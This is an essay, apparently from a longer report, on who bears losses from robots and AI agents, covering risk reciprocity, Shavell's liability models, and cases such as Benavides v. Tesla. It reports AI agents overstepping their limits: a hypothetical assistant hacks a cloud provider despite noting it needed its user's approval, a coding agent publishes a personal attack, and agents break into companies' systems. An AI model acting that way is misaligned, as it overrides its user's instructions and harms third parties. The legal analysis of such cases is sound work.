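Fletcher prefers a test of reciprocity, under which people have to put up with the risks they all impose on each other to roughly the same degree, but anyone injured by a greater or different kind of risk has a right to compensation. The test is based on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, but the houses below a plane pose no danger to it. In an English case that Fletcher discusses, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the mine's operator won. Fletcher thinks the operator would have lost in textile country, where many mills had reservoirs.

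On this view, the owner of the only robot in the street owes compensation to anyone the ice hits, unless the owner has an excuse, such as that nobody could have known about the danger. Fletcher does not conclude that the owner must stop using the robot. If every household had a robot and people walked beneath their neighbours' roofs, nobody would owe compensation for an accident unless they had been careless.

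Machines tend to make risks less reciprocal. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road put each other's lives in danger, but an empty robotaxi endangers a human driver while its owner risks only the car.

Even on a street full of robots, a pedestrian who cannot afford one would be exposed to risk without getting a comparable benefit from imposing risks on others. Nozick raises a similar objection to Charles Fried's proposal, in which people agree to pool the normal risks they impose on each other. He points out that a child killed by such a risk never got that benefit.

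Risks can also be reciprocal and still leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller about self-driving cars whose owners can choose how much the car favors their own safety over other people's. Each owner might choose a selfish setting, even though they would all prefer that everyone chose a more considerate one.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For the household robot, these considerations lead to the same result as Fletcher's test, because the owner gets the benefit and could close the pavement for an hour. The results might differ if the robot cleared the roof of a free clinic and the people walking beneath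 it were mostly the clinic's patients.

### A practice that benefits the people it endangers

Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Selfish car settings would fail this test, although they pass the test of reciprocity.

The household robot fails too, because the passers-by gain nothing. It could pass if the town had robots clear every roof, including those nobody cleared before, so that less ice fell on the pavement overall. A robot might still kill someone, but every pedestrian would have faced less risk with the robots than without them.

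Hansson's condition may be too strict. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. People who live under flight paths have a one in a million chance of such an injury in their lifetime. If Jeb gains nothing from aviation, the condition would prohibit flying planes over him, which few people would accept. A defender could reply that Jeb benefits from an economy that depends on air travel. But if the whole economy counts as the system, almost any risk will belong to a system that benefits its victims, including the risk from the household robot.

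Hansson's condition is most useful when the people who run a system can change who benefits from it. A town that licenses the robots, for example, could require owners to clear their neighbours' roofs as well. The condition is less convincing if it gives a veto to everyone who faces a risk as small as Jeb's.

### Whether compensation makes the exposure fair

Paying people is another way to give them something in return. Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if whoever does it pays anyone harmed, or allow it if they pay everyone exposed. He thinks paying everyone exposed would be fairer than Fried's pool but enormously cumbersome.

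Paying everyone in advance can also leave the victim with almost nothing. In Endörfer's example, $500,000 would fully compensate for an injury like Jeb's, and the chance of such an injury is one in a million, so everyone under the flight path would get 50 cents. A person who cared only about expected value would be indifferent between 50 cents now and $500,000 if injured. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that his 50 cents had settled the matter, and he uses this as an objection to ex ante contractualism. Most people would prefer to be insured for the $500,000, but he replies that they would accept a somewhat larger sum in advance, which would still leave Jeb with very little for the loss of his arm.

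Paying people afterwards is a better justification for exposing them to risk when nobody could have asked for their consent beforehand. Nozick limits this justification to acts for which prior agreement is impossible or very costly, and even then he does not think payment is always enough. In the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI could hardly have asked Hugging Face for permission, because it had not planned for its agents to go there. That strengthens Hugging Face's claim to payment for its repairs, but it does not excuse the missing safeguards, since contractualists on both sides agree that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk.

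Compensation also has limits. If the ice kills a passer-by, money can go only to the family. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to such a payment while alive, but that would spread small sums among everyone at risk without compensating the person who dies.

Compensation also doesn't reach people who are afraid but never hurt. In Nozick's example, someone hears that a neighbour broke an arm, sued and collected $2,000, and thinks the neighbour was lucky. The same person would spend a nervous month after being told "I may break your arm", even with $2,000 promised if it happened. A system that allowed such acts would frighten many people who were never hurt and so received no payment. The argument is weaker for a risk as small as the one from the roof, which hardly anyone would fear.

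Full compensation can also be an unfair price. It only makes up for the victim's loss, so whoever imposed the risk keeps the whole gain. In a negotiation, the passers-by might have demanded a share of what the robot was worth to its owner. Some acts are also wrong no matter how much the victim is paid. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aim it at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any damage. Even if the payment made up for the injury, the stranger could reject the rule because of how it allows people to treat each other.

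All this assumes that people who impose risks can pay for the harm they cause. Nozick was torn over whether to let people take risks when they can neither pay nor afford insurance. If they are allowed to, anyone they harm goes uncompensated, but a ban would also restrict people who would never have harmed anyone.

### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

In *Moral Predators*, Bradley Strawser (2010) argued that nobody should order a person to take an unnecessary risk of death. An army with a bomb-disposal robot, for example, should not send a soldier to defuse the bomb by hand. He concluded that commanders have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft in a justified operation if these can do the job as well as crewed planes. The duty applies only if using the drone does not make the force less able to fight justly, so it does not permit an army to protect a pilot by killing more bystanders.

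*The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (Paul Kahn, 2002) makes an argument similar to Fletcher's. Kahn argued that soldiers may kill each other because each side threatens the other. If one side can kill without danger, that justification weakens, and the fighting becomes more like police work, which permits force only against the guilty. Kahn also feared that enemies who could not reach the soldiers would attack civilians instead. Strawser replies that a force with a just cause does not owe its enemy a fair fight. Snipers and artillery crews have also long killed from a safe distance. But neither argument settles what soldiers owe to civilians, who threaten nobody whether or not a plane has a pilot.

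Martin Shaw argued in *The New Western Way of War* (2005) that Western governments feared the political consequences of military deaths and chose methods that moved the danger from soldiers to civilians. He called this risk-transfer war. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian weapons. NATO lost nobody in combat in 78 days of bombing, while Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombs killed about 500 civilians. The danger was clearly unequal, but we can't tell from these figures how many civilians would have lived if the pilots had flown lower, because a pilot under fire may also aim less well.

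In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror*, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin (2005) ranked a state's duty to protect its own soldiers above its duty to foreign bystanders in places it does not control. They saw a soldier as a citizen in uniform, whom the state needs a good reason to endanger. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer (2009) objected in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* that soldiers must take as much care around the enemy's civilians as they would around their own. They argued that if militants seized a village, soldiers should accept the same risks to spare the villagers, whether Israeli or foreign.

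The state's special duty to its soldiers is a good reason to spend more on their armour, but a weaker reason to move danger onto other people. Parents may feed their own child first, but may not protect that child by putting a neighbour's child in danger. Margalit and Walzer therefore have the stronger position on bystanders, though their rule does not specify exactly how much risk a soldier must accept.

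A remote weapon can ease this conflict, because an army can risk a machine instead of a soldier to protect a civilian. A drone crew in no danger can watch a house for hours, wait for the children to leave and call off the strike at the last moment. Civilians benefit only if the army uses its new safety to be more patient. If that safety leads the army to strike more often or at more doubtful targets, civilians may be worse off even though the army carries out each strike more carefully.

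The evidence that precise weapons protect civilians is mixed. Larry Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported in *Changing of the Guard* (2013) that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The data covered about a year, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that precision alone protects civilians. Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. In 2016 the US government estimated that 473 strikes outside its main war zones, most of them by drones, had killed 64 to 116 civilians between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801.

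Even less is publicly known about weapons that choose their own targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2009), in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, argued that they could be more restrained than soldiers because they would not need to shoot first to protect themselves. He was predicting what engineers could build, and testing that prediction would require casualty figures from similar missions by human soldiers.

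## Who carries the loss when everyone was careful

Even if the owner of a roof-clearing robot services it and closes the pavement during a thaw, a slab of ice can still hit someone. The victim has a broken shoulder and a hospital bill, although nobody was careless. The party left with the loss in such a case is the residual bearer.

Under negligence, people who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, so the victim bears the remaining loss when everyone was careful. Strict liability makes them pay whether or not they took care, which leaves that loss with the injurer, the economists' word for the person or firm whose activity caused the harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Economists have studied the general question since the 1960s, mainly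 by working out how each rule changes what people do before an accident.

### Care and activity

An operator decides both how carefully to do a task and how often to do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence law can secure the right amount of care but still leave the operator doing the task too often. The version of the model in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) fits on one line. Society wants the largest value of

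u(z) − z[x + p(x)h],

where:

- z is the activity level, or the number of times the operator runs the task;
- u(z) is the operator's total benefit from those runs;
- x is what the operator spends on care for each run;
- p(x) is the chance of an accident on each run, which falls as x rises;
- h is the harm if an accident happens.

The part in square brackets is the full cost of one run, which is care plus expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this cost. The operator should then add runs as long as the next one is worth more than its full cost.

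Under strict liability, the operator pays for all the harm, so its profit is the same expression as the net benefit to society, and the most profitable choice is also the best one for society. Under negligence, a court compares the operator's care with a standard. If the court sets the standard at the best level of x, the operator will meet it, because doing so costs less than paying for the accidents. But an operator who meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore leaves the expected harm, p(x)h, out of its calculation and adds runs as long as the next one is worth more than x, the cost of care.

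### A thousand jobs worth $30 each

Suppose a robot works near strangers. Without precautions, each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of harm. Spending $20 a run on precautions lowers the chance to 1 in 5,000.

| Cost per run | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Care | $0 | $20 |
| Expected harm to strangers | $100 | $20 |
| Full cost | $100 | $40 |

Spending $20 on care is worthwhile because it prevents $80 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator then accepts any job worth more than $20, although the full cost is $40, including $20 of expected harm that care doesn't prevent. On a thousand jobs worth $30 each, the operator earns $10,000 after paying for care, while strangers lose $20,000 on average, for a net loss of $10,000.

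There is about an 82% chance that all thousand runs finish without an accident. Otherwise, at least one stranger suffers $100,000 of harm and has no legal claim, because the operator took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the operator would expect to lose $10 on each job and would turn them all down.

The two rules can also produce the same number of runs but divide the gains differently. If each job were worth $45, the operator would accept every job under either rule. Under negligence, the operator would earn $25,000 and strangers would lose $20,000. Under strict liability, the operator would compensate the strangers for their losses and keep $5,000. These outcomes rank equally in Shavell's model because a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Fletcher's test of reciprocity favours strict liability here because the operator exposes strangers to a risk that they don't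 impose in return.

The choice of liability rule matters more when more danger remains after reasonable care. If $20 of care cut the chance of an accident to 1 in a million, the remaining expected harm would be ten cents a run, and few jobs would be worth doing under one rule but not the other. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, therefore recommends strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully.

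### What courts cannot check

In theory, a court could find an operator negligent for doing the $30 jobs at all, but it would need to know how many jobs there had been and what each was worth to the operator. Shavell doubts that courts can usually learn this, since they would have to find out, for example, how much pleasure someone gets from walking a dog. A robot's log could show how many jobs there were, but not what they were worth. An American legal commentary that Shavell quotes makes an exception for icy mountain roads, where simply driving may be negligent unless the route is very useful.

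A court could also discourage low-value jobs by demanding extra care. Shavell's 1980 article shows that the best negligence standard is usually stricter than the level of care that would be best if courts could control activity directly. In the example, requiring $35 of care per run would stop the $30 jobs. But if the extra $15 of care prevented no additional accidents, it would be wasted on every job worth doing.

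Negligence also fails to encourage precautions that a court cannot observe or evaluate. A construction firm might keep an old crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove the need for a new one. For AI systems, the most important example may be safety research, which Shavell mentioned in 1980. A court can see that a developer skipped testing, but it can hardly judge whether another $5 million of research would have been worthwhile. Under strict liability it doesn't have to, because the developer pays for accidents and so has its own reason to compare their expected cost with the cost of the research.

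### Charging the operator or the developer

When the operator is a business, its customers pay part of the loss. In Shavell's example, taxi fares under negligence don't include the cost of the harm that careful drivers still do to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of that harm, and people take fewer rides.

The rule matters less when the victims are customers who know how dangerous each firm is, because they can avoid the dangerous ones, which gives firms a reason to be safer. A cyclist at risk from a company's robotaxis can't create that pressure by riding with a competitor. Customers may also know only the average risk across an industry, and then no firm gains by being safer than the rest. Shavell concludes that in that case courts should reject the defence that customers assumed the risk.

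Making operators strictly liable encourages them to take every kind of care they can and to avoid jobs that are not worth their full cost. But it may not give the developer a reason to make the robot safer. Operators who pay for every accident want safer robots, but Guerra, Parisi and Pi point out in *Liability for robots II* (2021) that buyers cannot see how safe a robot is when they choose it. It is easier for a maker to pass the cost of accidents on to operators through its prices than for operators to press the maker for safety they cannot measure.

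Strict liability on the developer has the opposite problem. If the developer pays even when the operator was careless, the operator in the example has no financial reason to spend $20 on care. Expected harm rises back to $100 a run, so the developer can expect to pay $100,000 over a thousand runs. The operator also profits from any job worth more than nothing.

In both cases, someone who could make the work safer has no money at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, where the person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

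### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a rule that divides the loss according to who was careless. They call it manufacturer residual liability.

| | Victim was careful | Victim was careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator was careful** | Maker pays | Victim bears the loss |
| **Operator was careless** | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

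The maker pays when neither of the others was careless, even if the robot had no defect. This would cover what Guerra and colleagues call design limitations, where a robot behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Ordinary product liability may not cover such a case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American law on design defects has moved towards negligence, because the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

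The rule is meant mainly to encourage safety research. In the model, doubling the maker's investment in the robot halves the expected harm. Suppose investing $1 million leaves $4 million of expected harm, $2 million leaves $2 million, and $4 million leaves $1 million. Investment and harm together come to $5 million, $4 million and $5 million, so a maker that pays for the harm will invest $2 million. Without that liability, it would have less reason to do so. The maker also keeps paying for accidents with its older robots, which gives it a reason to update or replace them.

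The rule alone doesn't limit the number of runs, because a careful operator still pays nothing for accidents. Guerra and colleagues would solve this by having the maker charge for each use. In the worked example, the maker would add a $20 fee per run to cover its expected liability. Each run would then cost the operator $40, including care, so the operator would turn down the $30 jobs.

How the developer charges therefore matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to a language model. Customers use the model less if they pay by the token, a small unit of text, but a fixed subscription fee doesn't reduce their use because an extra task doesn't raise the fee.

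The table compares the four rules. It assumes that under the third, the developer pays even if the operator was careless.

| Rule | Who bears the loss if all were careful | Operator's care | Operator's activity | Developer's safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victim | Rewarded if a court can check it | Too high | Rewarded only if a court can judge it |
| Strict liability on the operator | Operator | Rewarded in full | Right level | Rewarded only if buyers can recognise a safer robot |
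| Strict liability on the developer | Developer | Not rewarded | Too high without a fee per run | Rewarded |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Developer | Rewarded if a court can check it | Too high without a fee per run | Rewarded |

In theory, manufacturer residual liability with a fee per run works best, but Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no legal system uses it, so it is untested in practice. They also assume perfect competition between manufacturers. Tsoy's model has a single AI provider, which may invest too little in safety because it cannot collect the full value of that safety in fees. Making the provider liable leads to a similar result. However, Tsoy models costs that the provider's business customers already bear, such as damage to their reputations, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The finding is therefore a weak guide to harm to strangers that nobody in the supply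 chain pays for.

Guerra and colleagues also treat the maker as a single firm and assume a human operator has some control over the robot. If the robot is fully autonomous, the operator's carelessness no longer matters, and the rule makes the maker strictly liable, with a defence if the victim was careless.

An incident in Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, shows how hard the rule could be to apply to AI agents. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom, including permission to blog, and had not reviewed the post. If leaving the agent unsupervised was careless, the operator would pay for any harm the post caused. Otherwise the maker would pay, but that could be the company that trained the model or whoever built the software that ran it.

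### Careless users

People may take less care when someone else pays for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. This is a serious objection to making the developer pay for everything, as the rise in expected harm from $20 to $100 shows. Manufacturer residual liability largely avoids the problem, because a careless operator still pays. The manufacturer also has a reason to build in recorders that show what the operator did, and it can usually get this evidence more easily than a victim can.

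But a maker that can avoid paying by proving the operator careless also has a reason to shift blame to the operator. A developer could add an approval prompt to every step and then argue that the user should have refused the dangerous one. Users approve nearly all such prompts, so this could turn them into the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. For the rule to work as intended, courts would have to ask whether an ordinary, reasonably attentive user would have spotted the danger. Logs of the interaction could help here too, and Yao wants courts to use them to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised.

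### Useful work that liability might prevent

Another objection is that strict liability discourages useful activities. Shavell finds this unpersuasive. In the worked example, strict liability stops only jobs worth less than $40, which cost more than they are worth.

That reply assumes that the operator receives the whole benefit. Suppose each $30 job also prevented $25 of harm to the neighbours, as a tank inspection might. The job would then be worth $55 in total and cost $40, but a strictly liable operator would still turn it down, while an operator liable only for negligence would do it. Strict liability can therefore prevent work that benefits outsiders unless someone pays the operator for that benefit. For example, a town could pay $25 for each inspection, which would give the operator a reason to do the work while still paying for any accidents.

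Applying strict liability to machines but negligence to people could also favor the more dangerous option. Suppose a careful human driver causes $5 of expected harm to strangers per trip and a robotaxi causes $1. If only the robotaxi company has to pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented, its costs rise by $1 a trip while the human driver's stay the same. Some passengers would then choose the human driver, although the robotaxi is safer.

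In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues suggest easing the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future driverless cars, and making them stricter for AI agents. Shavell's argument points instead to holding human drivers strictly liable as well when they hit pedestrians or cyclists. That would remove the distortion without leaving more victims to bear their own losses, but it would change the law for every driver.

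### Very large losses

A developer's potential liability may have no obvious limit. One fault in a shared model could cause accidents everywhere at once, as with a robotaxi fleet. Weil and colleagues think damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if, for example, an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. Yao warns that radically unpredictable liability could discourage innovation.

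A negligence rule would leave such a loss with the victims whenever nobody was careless, without making it any smaller. A company that does a million runs a year can treat $20 a run as an ordinary cost and build it into its prices, while one victim may have to find $100,000 at once. A cap on damages would make the developer's costs more predictable, but the victims would bear any loss above the cap.

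The objection is stronger when the loss is larger than everything the company owns. The company then has no financial reason to prevent the part it could never pay. Strict liability may therefore encourage safety least where the possible harm is greatest, and it cannot be the only protection against a catastrophe.

### Victims who can protect themselves

Potential victims can also affect the risk, though the discussion so far has considered only the operator and the developer. Pedestrians can look before crossing, and companies can lock down their servers. If victims always recovered their full losses, they would have less financial reason to take these precautions. The usual answer is to combine strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, so that a careless victim cannot recover the loss. Victims then have a reason to take any precaution that a court can check.

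They still have no financial reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on care and losses can solve this problem for both sides. Suppose one more trip by a driver and one more walk by a pedestrian each add $20 of expected harm. For both to choose the right amount of activity, the driver must pay the full $20 and the pedestrian must get nothing back. A liability rule can't do both, because the pedestrian receives whatever the driver pays.

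If the driver paid the government and the victim received no compensation, both would face the full cost of an accident. Shavell mentions this possibility in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and in 2020 he proposed a version of it for driverless cars. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would go uncompensated and would have no reason to sue. An injured cyclist, for example, would have to pay the hospital bill, which is hard to defend if the aim is to treat outsiders fairly.

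Lawmakers who want to compensate victims therefore have to decide whose behaviour it is more important to influence. Shavell usually favours influencing the injurer. A firm that uses explosives chooses its staff, its charges and its warnings, while its neighbours can do little except stay away. People also have a strong reason to avoid physical injury whoever pays for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that insurance typically creates more moral hazard for harm to others than for harm to oneself. It would also be undesirable for people to give up walking to work so that a company could run more robots.

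Shavell concedes that the argument from fear of injury does not apply when only property is at risk. Many losses from AI agents involve only property, and in the OpenAI incident some victims' weak security made the agents' work easier. If a developer automatically paid for every such loss, potential victims would have less reason to improve their security. The case for a contributory negligence defence is therefore stronger for break-ins by AI agents than for robots that hit pedestrians. Courts would still have to set a realistic standard, since a small company can reasonably protect itself against ordinary criminals but perhaps not against a model that finds flaws nobody knew about.

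## How the law now allocates the loss

No legal system uses the rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, so people harmed by an AI system must rely on older kinds of claim. They can argue that someone was negligent, that a product was defective, that the activity was dangerous enough for strict liability, or that a company is liable for its machine as it would be for an employee. In Britain, an insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident. The same accident can result in full compensation under one of these rules and none under another.

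### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA's working group examined a hypothetical case. Company Y sells an AI agent as a personal assistant that clicks and types on a screen as a person would. Its terms make users responsible for whatever the agent does and warn that it may act unexpectedly. A customer, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

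Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. Z has taken the usual security measures for its industry. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other people's documents public, and identity thieves steal from some of those people. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact step that requires Alice's approval, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

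Suppose Z loses $40,000 and ten strangers lose $3,000 each. All of them want compensation for the $70,000.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Z and the strangers must show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a foreseeable kind.

The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the firms involved could foreseeably harm outsiders. In Singapore, however, a duty of care also requires proximity, which is a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Y has never dealt with the ten strangers, and if it owes them a duty, it might owe one to everyone. The argument for a duty is that companies sell agents for large-scale use and that people already expect software makers to fix security flaws. The strangers would face another obstacle in England, where courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial losses like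 theirs.

If there is a duty, the next question is what reasonable care required of each party. The group started from what each party could control.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing known weaknesses | The case mentions no lapse |
| Tool provider | Limiting what the browser tool can do, for example by blocking harmful sites | The tool worked as intended |
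| Company Y | Testing the agent, building in approval steps and warning users | Y warned users of unexpected actions |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first, and perhaps watching it | She told it to ask, then slept |
| Cloud provider Z | Ordinary security, and perhaps measures to keep agents out | Z met the industry standard |

The standard for judging Alice's conduct is the hardest to set. The group suggested comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user" and questioned whether such a user should have to watch an agent constantly. An assistant that books a midnight class is of little use if the user has to stay up to supervise it.

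The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, nobody is liable in negligence, and Z and the strangers bear the whole $70,000.

What counts as reasonable care can also change. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. It does not bind courts but will probably influence them. The panel warned professionals that they might be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). By the same reasoning, an inspection contractor might one day be careless for sending a person into a tank when its competitors use a safer robot.

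### Proving the cause

Suppose Y had carelessly skipped a safety test. The victims would still have to show that the test would have prevented the hack. The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together. Models do not always describe accurately how they reached a decision, so the agent's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it acted. If that reasoning is accurate, it clears Alice, because the agent disregarded the instruction that should have stopped it.

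An expert might have to examine training data and code that the developer wants to keep secret. Some members of IMDA's group thought this made it almost impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong. Others replied that courts already deal with complicated evidence. Even if they are right, a stranger who has lost $3,000 can hardly pay for a technical investigation that might cost many times as much.

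The UKJT suggests one way to make causation easier to prove. English courts sometimes allow a claim when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to the same harm, though no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to show that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. As Mishcon de Reya explains, courts have used this approach for industrial disease and medical negligence, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. It would help a claimant if the developer had trained the model badly and Y had also skipped its tests, but not if both had been careful.

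### What the defendant could have foreseen

For negligence, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. In one of IMDA's examples, a company does not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other people's accounts. But it can foresee financial losses, such as those from bad trades, so it may still be liable.

Alice's case is harder. The group thought a court might see hacking a cloud provider as an abnormal escalation from booking classes and restaurants. Agents are known to be unpredictable, but that does not settle the question, because "something unexpected" is too vague to count as a type of harm.

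The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But if a person deliberately misuses the system, the UKJT considers the developer unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it.

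The result could depend on how broadly a court describes the act. Hacking a cloud provider to book a class sounds bizarre, but a court could also describe it as exceeding authority to finish a task, which agents often do. The date also matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, two months after IMDA published its paper, that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. A developer whose agent does the same in 2027 will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

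### Defective products

Product liability can help a victim who cannot prove carelessness. The maker of a defective product pays for the harm the product causes even if the maker was careful, but the victim has to show that the product was defective.

Product liability also applies only if the law counts the AI system as a product. Singapore's rules cover only narrow categories of goods and do not cover losses from AI. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to tangible goods, so it can cover a robot with faulty software but probably not an agent used over the internet.

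The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026, as IMDA notes. People, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work.

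If Alice's case happened in the EU, the directive would probably leave all $70,000 with the victims, because Z is a company and the strangers' documents were leaked but not destroyed. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as money stolen by an identity thief. A stranger could claim if the agent had wiped their family photographs or if they became clinically depressed. The other strangers might have a claim under data protection law, which IMDA left out of its study. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

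The directive is much more useful to someone injured by a robot. A resident with lung damage from a leaking tank could claim against the robot's maker without a contract. A court could order the maker to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the resident showed that one was likely but the technology made proof excessively difficult. Makers are also responsible for harmful software updates. They may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove that defence.

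The resident still has to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that misses fewer thin patches than human inspectors do may not be defective. Product liability therefore deals with faults better than with the risk that remains in a good machine.

The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some other claims for harm from AI, but it dropped the proposal.

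### A jury divides the loss

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility for a bystander's death between a driver and a carmaker. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to the car news site Electrek.

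The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

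If $43 million was a third of the compensation, the total was about $130 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so the driver would owe the other $87 million or so. Few drivers could pay that much. If the party with the larger share has no money, the victims can be left with most of the loss even after a court finds that two parties caused a death.

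Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on February 20, 2026, ruling that the evidence had "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Tesla's supporters focus mainly on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible and that the driver was mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on Tesla's $43 million share. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

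The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to what it sees as a new duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Carmakers need some idea of what the law expects of them, but if following industry practice were always enough, no company would have a legal reason to install a better safeguard before its competitors did.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which a reservoir flooded a coal mine, created a form of strict liability in 1868. A landowner who brings something unusual onto their land that is likely to cause damage if it escapes must pay for that damage, even if they were not careless. Singapore courts have applied the rule to hot works such as welding.

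Some members of IMDA's group found the comparison with an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly useful. Others were reluctant to classify agents as dangerous things. The comparison fits an agent that breaks out of a sealed test better than it fits Alice's assistant, which Y deliberately sold for use on the open internet.

A court would have to extend the rule a long way to cover even an escaped agent. In England, the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so a resident could not use it to claim compensation for lung damage.

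American courts have a similar rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they mostly limit it to uncommon activities, a limit that Shavell criticises. Using an AI agent to write software or book a class is now common, while testing how well an unreleased model can hack with its safety filters switched off is still uncommon. A court could therefore apply strict liability to such tests without extending it to every user of an agent.

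Lawmakers could also write a new rule. Under one that IMDA's group discussed, the model developer, system provider and deployer would share liability from the start. Z and the strangers could claim against any of them, and the firms would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

Members worried that harm from an agent could spread without limit and that firms might abandon some markets. They considered capping liability or limiting how many steps away from the agent a victim could be and still recover. If liability stopped at the first system the agent damaged, Z could recover its $40,000 but the strangers might recover nothing.

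Another objection was that strict liability treats firms that invest in testing the same as firms that do not. This is true of a single accident, but a developer whose tests halve the number of hacks also roughly halves the damages it pays over time.

### An insurer that pays first

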